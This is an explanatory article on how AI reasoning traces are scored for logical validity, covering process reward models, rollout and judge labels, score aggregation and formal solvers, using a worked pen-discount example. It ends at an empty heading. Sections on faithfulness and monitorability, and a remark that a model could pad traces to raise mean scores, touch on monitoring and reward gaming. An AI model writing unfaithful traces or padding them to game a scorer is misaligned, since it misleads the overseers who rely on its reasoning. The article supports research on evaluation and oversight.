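# Scoring AI reasoning for logical validity, and how the scoring affects training

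## What a reasoning trace is and what makes it valid

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. People read traces to find out where a model went wrong or to watch for misbehaviour. They also use scorers to mark traces as good or bad in some respect. A scorer can be a person, a trained model or an ordinary program. Scoring a trace for logical validity means judging whether each part follows from what came before it, separately from whether the final answer is right.

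Written-out reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that models solved many problems better when prompted to work step by step. The technique soon moved into training, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. In a method called STaR, researchers had a model write traces, kept those that ended in the right answer, and trained the model further on them. Today's reasoning models take this idea much further, with longer traces and rewards for those that succeed.

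*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of scoring methods, distinguishes the question (including any accompanying documents), the trace and the answer. Many methods split the trace into steps, which may be sentences, lines or paragraphs, and score each one. Simple rules split at full stops or blank lines, but models format their text differently, so the same rule can produce long steps for one model and short steps for another. This matters because the share of valid steps depends on where the trace is split.

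Most of what follows uses one example. A customer orders twelve pens at 3 euros each, and orders over 30 euros get 10% off. How much does the order cost?

| Step | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 pens at 3 euros each cost 36 euros. | 12 pens at 3 euros each cost 36 euros. |
| 2 | 36 is more than 30, so the discount applies. | 36 is more than 30, so the discount applies. |
| 3 | 10% of 36 is 3.60. | 10% of 36 is 4.60. |
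| 4 | 36 minus 3.60 is 32.40. | 36 minus 4.60 is 32.40. |
| Answer | 32.40 euros | 32.40 euros |

Step 3 of the invalid trace makes the discount one euro too large. Step 4 then gets the subtraction wrong by one euro in the other direction (36 minus 4.60 is 31.40). The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

### How a score changes a model

Scores can be used to report results, pick the best of several responses, or steer a search while the model is still working on a problem. None of these uses alters the model. In reinforcement learning, however, the model attempts a question many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the better ones more likely.

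A common procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. As *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) sets it out, the model writes a group of responses to one question, and a verifier gives each response *i* a reward r*ᵢ*, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure turns the rewards into advantages:

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

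Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage. The update makes tokens more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the gain from moving any token's probability far from its value when the model wrote the response.

Suppose the group for the pen question has four traces: the valid one, the invalid one and two that end in a wrong price. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The sentence "10% of 36 is 4.60" therefore gets the same positive advantage as the sentence "10% of 36 is 3.60". *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls this coarse credit assignment, because a single number covers every step in the response, good or bad.

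An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. A process reward depends on the steps, so it needs a scorer that can judge them, such as a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. A grader is any scorer whose output is used in the reward. Prominent published training recipes have relied mainly on outcome rewards. Puduppully and colleagues point to two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and for the required output format, and Kimi K1.5's reward also depended largely on the final answer. Such training favours traces that help the model reach right answers, but it doesn't require the trace to be a valid derivation.

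### Validity in logic and validity in traces

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid deductive argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. For example, this argument is valid even though its premises are false: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true.

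Under this definition, an invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. All three statements were true when he was pope, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a gardener could live there too. The invalid pen trace fails in much the same way.

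Formal validity is hard to apply directly to ordinary prose, because sentences with the same grammar can have different logical forms. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck" doesn't imply that Clinton is a duck. Logicians avoid this problem by using artificial languages in which grammar and logical form coincide. People also leave out premises. Even the valid pen trace omits the premise that "10% off" means subtracting a tenth of the total, and a strict formal test would reject the trace until someone added it.

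People who score AI traces therefore use looser definitions of validity, and Lee and Hockenmaier find two in general use. In factual and commonsense reasoning, a step is usually considered valid if the earlier steps entail it or, in a weaker version, do not contradict it. In mathematics and formal logic, validity usually means correctness, which requires accurate calculation and the right conclusion from the stated premises.

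The choice of definition affects the verdict. The step "10% of 36 is 4.60" fails both the correctness test and strict entailment. It could pass the weaker version, because nothing earlier in the trace mentions a tenth of 36 for it to contradict. If the last step were changed to "36 minus 4.60 is 31.40", it would be valid on either definition, because the arithmetic is accurate and it follows from the step before it. The order still would not cost 31.40, because the 4.60 from the previous step is wrong.

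A step is valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps without error, a definition that covers both uses well enough. For a whole trace, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) requires steps that are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many measures in the literature into four criteria, one of which is validity. For each criterion, the pen problem gives an example of a step that fails it.

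**Groundedness** is whether a step is true to the information in the question or its sources. "Twelve pens at 4 euros each cost 48 euros" is ungrounded because the question gives the price as 3 euros, even though the multiplication is correct. Groundedness resembles the requirement that a sound argument have true premises, but it is judged against the supplied text rather than the world. If the shop really charges 4 euros and the question gives 3, a grounded trace uses 3.

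**Validity** concerns the inference. "10% of 36 is 4.60" fails it, though the trace has read the question correctly.

**Coherence** means that everything a step relies on has already appeared. Suppose a trace goes straight from "the pens cost 36 euros" to "now subtract the 3.60". The second step is incoherent because 3.60 has not appeared before. In Lee and Hockenmaier's scheme it is still valid, because the number can be deduced from the question and the earlier steps. Coherence is the most subjective of the criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier mention that one group of annotators marked a trivial statement, that a part of something is present in the whole, as a necessary step, while another group did not.

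**Utility** is whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. "Twelve is an even number" is true but doesn't help find the price. Some researchers measure utility as progress along a known solution. Others estimate how likely the model is to reach the correct answer if it continues from that step, which requires knowing the answer but doesn't require people to mark the steps.

The criteria measure different things, but one step can fail several. A strict scorer might well call the 4-euro step invalid as well as ungrounded, since the question entails no such price. The difference between validity and utility matters most for training. A measure based only on whether a step tends to lead to the right answer can reward the false step 3 of the invalid trace if the model reliably makes the compensating mistake afterwards.

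### Faithfulness and monitorability

All four criteria apply to the text of the trace. Faithfulness concerns how that text relates to the model. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier note that "faithful" most often means consistent with the question or the previous steps, which amounts to groundedness and validity. The sense that concerns the model is much more demanding. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model's internal activations encode the content of the step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output.

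A model trained on the pen problem might recall 32.40 and then write out the four correct steps without having used them to get the answer. The trace would be valid but unfaithful. If a model actually computed 4.60 and got the subtraction wrong, its trace would be faithful but invalid. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that includes models following mistaken reasoning to a wrong answer, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) both report no reliable link between faithfulness and correct answers.

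Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a trace what a model is doing or will do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures it through legibility, which is whether a human can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Monitorability also depends on the monitor. Li and colleagues define a behaviour as monitorable for a given class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on cases set aside for the test. A trace in private shorthand might be valid and faithful but useless to every available monitor. The pen trace is invalid but easy to monitor, because anyone can see from it that the model applied the discount.

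Outsiders often can't score the trace itself. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers its customers the raw reasoning, a summary of it or no readable reasoning, while OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hesitation and backtracking and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, the summary "applied the 10% discount to get 32.40" would hide both errors in the invalid trace. Anyone who reports a validity score should therefore say which text the scorer had.

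### Why a right answer is not enough

An invalid trace can reach the right answer even when its errors don't cancel out. Puduppully and colleagues studied synthetic school mathematics problems whose generator records which quantities each step should use, so that a program can check the trace. In one problem, the number of manatees per salt marsh and the number of salivary glands per manatee are both 21. A step that adds up a manatee's organs can use the number of manatees in place of the number of glands and still produce the correct total. In other traces, a wrong value doesn't affect the answer because a later step multiplies it by zero. On the hardest problems in their test, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid traces, though the models were small and had trained only on this kind of problem.

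The model may also get the answer from somewhere other than the trace. Nwadike and colleagues base their case for scoring validity on this possibility. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate ideas, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. Many questions in "reasoning" benchmarks can be answered without such a search. One of their examples asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which a model can answer by remembering the phrase "appeal to ignorance". Another asks where someone might go to be where the people are, and a model can pick "populated areas" from the options by word association. A benchmark's accuracy figure combines correct answers reached in these ways with worked solutions, and it does little to help a developer find out what went wrong in a particular case.

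Nwadike and colleagues argue that outside researchers usually cannot inspect the internals of the leading models, so the written trace is the evidence they can check. A faithful trace reflects what the model relied on, but the reasoning in it may still be bad. They conclude that validity bears most directly on claims about reasoning ability. They add that one wrong step can do damage in tutoring, or in an agent that acts on its intermediate results, even when the final answer is right.

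They grade the evidence accordingly. Level 0 evidence includes only final answers. Level 1 adds untested traces. Level 2 includes two measures of how many steps pass a verifier. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each trace, averaged over all traces. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step passes. For the two pen traces, answer accuracy is 100%. All four steps are valid in the valid trace, and two of four are valid in the invalid trace, so the step validity rate is 75% and the verified solution rate is 50%.

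This is a good argument against relying on accuracy alone, but a weaker one for treating validity as proof of reasoning, because a model that can recall an answer may also be able to recall a valid derivation. Nwadike and colleagues accept that a valid-looking trace may play no part in producing the answer, and they recommend testing this separately by altering a step and checking whether the result changes as expected. The verified solution rate also penalizes self-correction, which is a problem for long traces. If a model writes "10% of 36 is 4.60" and then corrects the error, the whole trace still counts as a failure because one step failed. Lee and Hockenmaier make the same criticism of existing step-by-step measures in general, which were not designed for traces with hesitation and backtracking.

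Level 2 also depends on its verifier. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, such as recomputing the arithmetic or checking a proof. Where no such check exists, they accept an AI judge with a written rubric as weaker evidence. How well can these scorers, including human experts, tell a valid step from an invalid one?

Another question is whether scoring a model's reasoning changes the model even when nobody intends it to. A held-out evaluation should leave the model unchanged because nobody uses the results to train it, while a grader changes the model by design. Spillover is an intermediate case, in which a reward computed only from the output also changes the trace.

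## Scoring each step with a trained model or an AI judge

A program can recompute 10% of 36, but it can't readily decide whether one paragraph of a geometry argument follows from the one before. Developers use language models to score steps like that. They either train a process reward model on traces with labeled steps or prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge. In both cases, they have to choose how to divide a trace into steps, what counts as a bad step, and how to combine the step scores into one score for the trace.

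### Cutting the trace into steps

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried three ways of splitting reasoning into steps: at sentence ends, at line breaks, and by tags that the model writes around each step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning at blank lines, which they describe as a convention in recent work.

In the scorer that Jia and colleagues built, a language model processes the trace once, from left to right. At each boundary, a small added layer turns the model's internal state into a probability that the trace so far contains an error. The score at step 3 of the pen problem therefore depends only on the question and steps 1 to 3. An AI judge that receives the whole trace at once can also use step 4 when it scores step 3.

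Splitting a solution into long steps can hide an error. For example, a model might write "10% of 36 is 4.60. Wait, it is 3.60." as one paragraph. Scoring by paragraph treats this as a single step that ends with the right number, while scoring by sentence separates the invalid step from the correction.

### Why labels usually stop at the first error

Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. This definition is hard to apply to steps that come after an error. In the variant of the pen trace that ends with "36 minus 4.60 is 31.40", one annotator could reasonably mark the last step correct because the arithmetic is right, while another could reasonably mark it wrong because the price is wrong.

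Many researchers therefore record only the position of the first erroneous step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* because the correctness of later steps can become ambiguous. Jia and colleagues get much the same result by labelling prefixes. A prefix is the trace up to and including a given step, and it is bad if it contains an error anywhere, so every longer prefix is bad too. In the invalid pen trace, the prefixes ending at steps 1 and 2 are good, and those ending at steps 3 and 4 are bad.

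First-error labels omit any later mistakes, such as the second one in the pen trace, where 36 minus 4.60 comes out as 32.40. A trace with one mistake followed by thirty sound steps gets the same kind of label as a trace where every step after the first mistake is also wrong. These labels are enough to compute Nwadike and colleagues' verified solution rate, which depends only on whether every step passes, but not the step validity rate.

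### Labels from human annotators

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Annotators rated each step good, neutral or bad, and stopped at the first error. The researchers favoured solutions that had a wrong final answer but were rated highly by the current version of the scorer, because these showed where the scorer was going wrong.

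In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), researchers tested the resulting process reward model with best-of-N selection. They generated many solutions to each test problem, took the one the model scored highest, and counted how often it had the right final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model's choices were right for 78.2% of the problems. A scorer trained only on final answers reached 72.4%, and taking the most common answer reached 69.6%. The gap between the two scorers widened as the number of solutions grew.

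These figures describe models from 2023, and the comparison matters more than the absolute values. The comparison is only indirect evidence about validity, because best-of-N selection measures whether the chosen answer is right. A scorer can do well on this test by preferring traces that look likely to succeed, without identifying any invalid steps.

Human labels are also expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that human evaluation costs more as traces get longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors once tasks approach expert difficulty.

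### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without annotators by changing what the label means. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut the trace off after the step and have a model, which they call the completer, write N continuations (also called rollouts). They then compare each continuation's final answer with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

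soft label = number of continuations that reach the right answer ÷ N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose the completer starts from the false step "10% of 36 is 4.60" and writes eight continuations. Two carry the error through to a price of 31.40, and the other six repair it and reach the correct price, 32.40. The soft label for the step is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the hard label is 1. Both labels are high even though the step is invalid, because they measure how useful the step is to this particular completer.

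A valid step can also score lower than a false one. "36 is more than 30, so the discount applies" is valid, but if the completer is bad at percentages, only four of eight continuations might succeed. The step would then score 0.5, below the false step. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that people use the name "process reward model" both for scorers that estimate whether a step is correct and for scorers that estimate whether the trace will eventually succeed. To interpret a step score, a reader needs to know which kind of scorer produced it.

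Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps from school-level problems that they had annotated by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives. If a false step leaves each continuation a one-in-five chance of ending at the right answer, the hard label wrongly marks it correct 20% of the time with one continuation, 59% with four and 83% with eight. The soft label averages 0.2 however many continuations there are, and Wang and colleagues found that soft labels moved closer to the human ones as N grew. They still trained their scorer on hard labels with N = 8, because hard labels fit a standard training pipeline and they saw no substantial difference in the resulting scorer. The completer also produced clearly worse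 labels when its training data left out the questions in the test, so labels for unfamiliar problems are probably less reliable.

Math-Shepherd did well for its time in best-of-N selection. Choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached 44.5% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, against 40.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 39.4% for picking the most common answer. It also beat a scorer trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times larger and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than from the open models they were testing. The test may also have favored Math-Shepherd, since best-of-N selection counts correct final answers and rollout labels estimate the chance of reaching one.

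Some errors in rollout labels are easy to remove. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each continuation that reaches the right answer explicitly corrects the step under test. Continuations that do are counted as failures. If five of the six successful pen continuations contain a sentence like "wait, 10% of 36 is 3.60", the label falls from 0.75 to 0.125. The sixth might wrongly assert that 36 minus 4.60 is 32.40. It would probably pass the check because it corrects nothing explicitly, yet this is the kind of invalid success that is most important for a validity score to detect.

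### Labels from AI judges

An AI judge can look for the faulty inference directly, without continuations. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that scorers trained on rollout labels did worse than those trained on labels from an AI judge or from people. The paper attributes this to noise in the rollout labels. The model writing the continuations can reach right answers through wrong steps, so the labels can put the error in the wrong place.

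The same work then combined the two methods through consensus filtering, which kept a sample only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained. A scorer trained on them located errors much better than one trained on the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Filtering therefore reduced the amount of training data needed, but it required labelling every sample twice. In best-of-N selection the three scorers performed almost equally well, which is further reason not to treat that test as a measure of validity.

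Judges also make random errors, and taking a majority vote over repeated checks can correct some of them. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model verify each solution sixteen times and took a majority vote on every step. They also labeled 788 steps themselves without looking at the judge's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single verification.

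That is a real gain, but smaller than one might hope. If the sixteen verifications made independent mistakes at the same rate on every step, a vote would agree with the annotators about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the judge tends to get the same steps wrong each time, and no amount of voting can fix that. (Mistakes by the annotators could account for part of it.)

Rahman and colleagues also tried giving the judge the correct answer to the problem. Scorers trained on the resulting labels did worse than scorers trained on the vote. They explain that the judge anchors on the answer, passing flawed steps when the final answer is right and failing sound steps when it is wrong. For the invalid pen trace, a judge given 32.40 as the reference answer would be more likely to accept the 4.60.

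### Training on the first error

Once the labels exist, a process reward model learns to predict them. Let r*ₜ* be the scorer's probability that step *t* is correct, given the question and the steps up to that point. In the formulation that Gadetsky and colleagues set out, the scorer's log-probability that the first error is at step *j* is

log p(*j*) = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r*ⱼ₋₁* + log(1 − r*ⱼ*)

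If the trace has no error, the sum includes log r*ₜ* for every step. Training adjusts the scorer's parameters to maximize the average log-probability of the labelled position.

Suppose the scorer gives the four steps of the invalid pen trace probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.30 of being correct. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.74. The probability that the trace has no error is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 0.06. Training on the label "step 3" raises the scores of steps 1 and 2 and lowers the score of step 3. The scorer learns nothing about step 4 from this trace, because that step's score isn't used to calculate the probability of a first error at step 3.

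Many process reward models use a more familiar objective, cross-entropy on each labelled step separately. When a trace's labels stop at the first error, the two objectives are the same except for sign and averaging. They differ when later steps are also labelled, as they are when the labels come from rollouts.

Gadetsky and colleagues also found a way to train a process reward model on this objective's structure without step labels or known answers. They take a trace and a guess about which step contains the first error, then write a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the guessed step. An ordinary language model reads the marked trace, and the probabilities it assigns to the signs determine the guess's score. For the pen trace, the guess "step 3" scores well if the model assigns a high probability to a plus after steps 1 and 2 and to a minus after step 3. The process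 reward model learns to propose positions that score well.

The method scores several traces together in a single prompt, so that the earlier traces and their signs serve as examples for the later ones. The joint score could become very high when the method placed the error at the same position in every trace, regardless of where the real errors were, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction. With this correction, the trained scorer's accuracy at locating the first error was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the same base model judging each trace separately. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a scorer trained on human labels. Because the method's only source of information is the base model's existing judgment of what is plausible, the new scorer is likely to miss fallacies that the base model regularly misses.

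### Steps that the model takes back

Long traces contain many retractions, such as "10% of 36 is 4.60" followed by "wait, 10% of 36 is 3.60" and a correct subtraction. Under the first-error convention, every step from the 4.60 onward counts as wrong, even after the correction. The scorer in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) is designed to work this way, and its published examples show high scores up to the first error, a sharp drop there and low scores afterwards. This is appropriate when later steps build on the mistake, but not when the trace has corrected it.

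Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that an intermediate error need not lead to a wrong outcome, because later reasoning may fix it. Their scorer keeps a running probability that the derivation is currently free of unresolved errors. For each new step it estimates a break probability, that the step spoils a valid derivation, and a repair probability, that it restores an invalid one. If g*ₜ* is the running probability after step *t*, the update is

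g*ₜ* = g*ₜ₋₁* × (1 − break*ₜ*) + (1 − g*ₜ₋₁*) × repair*ₜ*

The table applies this to the pen problem with invented probabilities, starting from a running score of 0.95 after step 2. The last column shows the score if repair is impossible, as in the first-error convention.

| Step | Break | Repair | Score | Score without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 36 is 4.60. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
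| Wait, 10% of 36 is 3.60. | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 36 minus 3.60 is 32.40. | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A final score of 0.90 means that the derivation as it now stands is probably valid, even though the earlier step "10% of 36 is 4.60" is still false. The running score can therefore be used to judge whether the final price rests on good reasoning, but counting invalid steps requires a separate label for each step.

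Repairs are also harder to learn than breaks. Gan and colleagues train partly on PRM800K, which has no labels after the first error and therefore no human examples of a repair, so the scorer has to learn repairs mainly from traces labelled only by their final answer. When such a trace ends correctly, training raises its final score by lowering a break probability or raising a repair probability at some step. The invalid pen trace ends correctly, so training on it could teach the scorer that "36 minus 4.60 is 32.40" is a repair. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using traces that an AI judge has already filtered, which excludes many that reach a right answer through an invalid derivation.

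A prompted judge can examine the retraction itself. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) gives a judge the full trace and instructs it to find the places where the model checks itself, often marked by "wait" or "hold on". The judge then works out independently whether the earlier step was right, and rates the reflection on five principles. The independent check is needed because a model can retract a correct step. For example, it might write the correct value, 3.60, and then "wait, it should be 4.60", which looks like careful self-correction.

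### Scorers that write a critique, and rubric judges

Some scorers write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Rahman and colleagues trained a version of their scorer to write a short rationale for each step before marking the step correct or incorrect. For step 3 of the pen problem, a rationale might read "a tenth of 36 is 3.60, not 4.60". A person can check an objection like that more directly than a score of 0.20 with no explanation.

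However, writing a rationale did not make the verdicts more accurate. Rahman and colleagues trained two scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same voted labels, one to give only verdicts and the other to write rationales too. They tested both on the ProcessBench benchmark, which measures whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. The verdict-only scorer reached 67.5 and the rationale-writing scorer reached 65.7. The gap was wider with labels from single verifications (63.9 against 59.8), perhaps because the rationale-writing scorer was also learning to imitate faulty rationales. Earlier work had found that rationales help, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiments the rationale-writing scorer did better as a training reward.

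They also tried having the judge review its own work. It wrote a verification, criticized it for missed errors and wrongly flagged steps, and merged the two into a final version. This worked better than a single verification but not as well as voting on each step.

A rubric judge grades a trace against written criteria, usually as a whole rather than step by step. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, give GPT-4o-mini the question, the model's full response, the right answer and a rubric based on Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria. The judge awards between 1 and 5 points on each of four dimensions:

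- faithfulness, which here means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, and not whether the trace shows what led the model to its answer
- coherence, or logical flow between the steps
- utility, or whether each step contributes to the solution with correct calculations
- factuality, or whether the trace keeps to the information in the problem

Pathak and colleagues score a trace by subtracting 1 from each grade, dividing each result by 4 and taking the average. If the invalid pen trace got 2, 3, 2 and 5, its score would be (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.50. Half of that score would come from the perfect grade for factuality, which the trace would earn by copying the price and quantity correctly.

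Pathak and colleagues found that the grades for faithfulness, coherence and utility rise and fall almost together, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, while factuality is largely separate, so averaging the four grades in effect counts logical quality three times and factuality once.

Ten people graded 500 samples to validate the judge. The judge came within one point of the human grade 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. The correlation is better evidence, because coming within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. A judge that always gave a 3 would meet it for every human grade from 2 to 4. The judge is also given the right answer. Rahman and colleagues' finding about anchoring suggests that this could lead it to score traces like the invalid pen trace too highly, and agreement averaged over all samples might not reveal that.

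The "filtered" in the title refers to scoring only traces in which the model is most confident. Pathak and colleagues sample sixteen traces per problem and estimate the model's confidence in each from the probabilities of the trace's least likely tokens. They then score a sample from the most confident 10%, on the grounds that deployed systems usually act on one confident output. Two models that tied at 63.6% accuracy on MATH problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on this measure.

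They also compared the rubric scores with those of a process reward model. The two correlated at 0.78 among the most confident traces, but at only 0.15 across all traces. So the ranking of an ordinary sample of traces by "reasoning quality" may depend largely on which scorer is used.

### Combining step scores into one

A step-by-step scorer gives each step its own score, and these must be combined to score the whole trace. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, so a trace gets the score of its worst step. Under the first-error objective, the product of the scores is the scorer's probability that no step contains an error. The mean is similar to the step validity rate, but it averages probabilities instead of pass-or-fail results.

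| Trace | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pen trace (0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Invalid pen trace (0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.30) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 40 valid steps, each 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 40 steps, one false at 0.20, the rest 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.95 |

All three methods separate the two pen traces. In a forty-step trace, however, one false step barely lowers the mean, and a model could raise the mean by padding the trace with trivial steps. A false step lowers the product much more, but the product also penalizes length, because forty valid steps scored at 0.97 each multiply to 0.30. A four-step trace with one step at 0.40 and three at 0.97 has a product of 0.37, so it would score higher than the long valid trace.

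Taking the minimum step score avoids both problems but makes the result depend on a single score. If a scorer gives a very low score to 2% of valid steps, and these errors are independent, a valid four-step trace has an 8% chance of containing at least one such score, and a valid forty-step trace has a 55% chance. A threshold set on short traces will therefore reject many valid long ones.

Jia and colleagues use a compromise between the worst step and the average. They work with error probabilities, so the worst step has the highest value. Each step's probability *pₜ* gets a weight proportional to e^(*pₜ*/α), and the trace's score is the weighted average. Lowering α, called the temperature, gives the worst step more weight. The error probabilities for the invalid pen trace are 0.02, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.70, with a maximum of 0.80 and a mean of 0.39. The weighted average is 0.77 when α is 0.1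 and 0.52 when α is 1.

They also use this formula for training, so they don't need step labels. The scorer must produce step probabilities whose weighted average predicts whether the final answer is wrong. When they tried the plain maximum instead, the scorer soon gave meaningful values only at the last step, because the complete trace is enough to predict the answer and the scorer could ignore the earlier steps. The weighted average prevents this by giving every step some influence on the result.

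The approach assumes that a trace with a right answer contains no error. The invalid pen trace has a right answer but contains an error, so the approach would label it "no error", and training would lower the error probability that the scorer had correctly given step 3.

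## Checking steps with formal logic and testing for contradictions

A formal checker applies the logician's definition of validity directly, while trained scorers and AI judges estimate whether a step is valid. Someone first has to translate the step, and everything it relies on, from prose into a formal language in which each expression has exactly one meaning. A program called a solver then searches for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is no such case, the step is valid.

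### The pen order as a logic problem

Let *t* be the total before any discount, *d* the discount and *p* the price to pay, all in euros. The pen question then becomes three premises:

- *t* = 12 × 3
- if *t* > 30, then *d* = *t* ÷ 10; otherwise *d* = 0
- *p* = *t* − *d*

The translator has already had to supply the premise that the question leaves out, about what "10% off" means.

To check the step "10% of 36 is 3.60", the solver keeps the premises, adds the opposite of the claim (*d* ≠ 3.60) and looks for values that satisfy them all. No such values exist, because the premises force *t* to be 36 and *d* to be 3.60, so the step follows. For "10% of 36 is 4.60", the solver adds *d* ≠ 4.60 and finds *t* = 36, *d* = 3.60 and *p* = 32.40. These values are a counterexample because they make the premises true and the claim false. Anyone can confirm this by putting the numbers into the premises.

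Step 4 of the invalid trace, "36 minus 4.60 is 32.40", is harder to check. If the translator writes its claim as *p* = 32.40, the verdict depends on which premises the solver receives.

| Premises used to check *p* = 32.40 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Pass | The correct price really is 32.40 |
| The question and steps 1 to 3 | Pass | The premises contradict each other, so no counterexample can exist |
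| Only *t* = 36, *d* = 4.60 and *p* = *t* − *d* | Fail | Counterexample: *p* = 31.40 |

Most readers would take "checking the step" to mean the last row. The middle row reflects a rule of classical logic that contradictory premises entail every statement. A checker that doesn't test whether the premises can all be true together could therefore pass every step after a false one. In this trace, the premises can't all be true once step 3 has added *d* = 4.60.

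### Solvers, provers and proof assistants

The pen problem suits a solver such as Z3, which combines logical search with built-in rules for arithmetic. Z3 checks whether any values satisfy the formulas and, if some do, can supply them. On hard problems, it may return "unknown" instead.

Other problems involve claims about everyone or someone, such as "everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles". First-order logic can express such claims, and programs such as Prover9 search for proofs in it. Prover9 adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. No program can settle every question in first-order logic, so a prover needs a time limit, and a valid step may fail the check because its proof takes too long to find.

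A person or an AI model writes a proof, and Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks it. Leonardo de Moura began the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. The article also describes the idea behind Lean, which is that a mathematical statement corresponds to a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that a program has the right type. Mathematicians have used Lean to build Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs.

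People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, short commands that search for or calculate parts of a proof, instead of writing every inference by hand. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks each inference the tactics produce against the basic rules of logic. A faulty tactic can make a proof fail, but a correct kernel will still reject any invalid proof, so users need to trust far less code than they run. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

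### Rewarding a model for steps that pass

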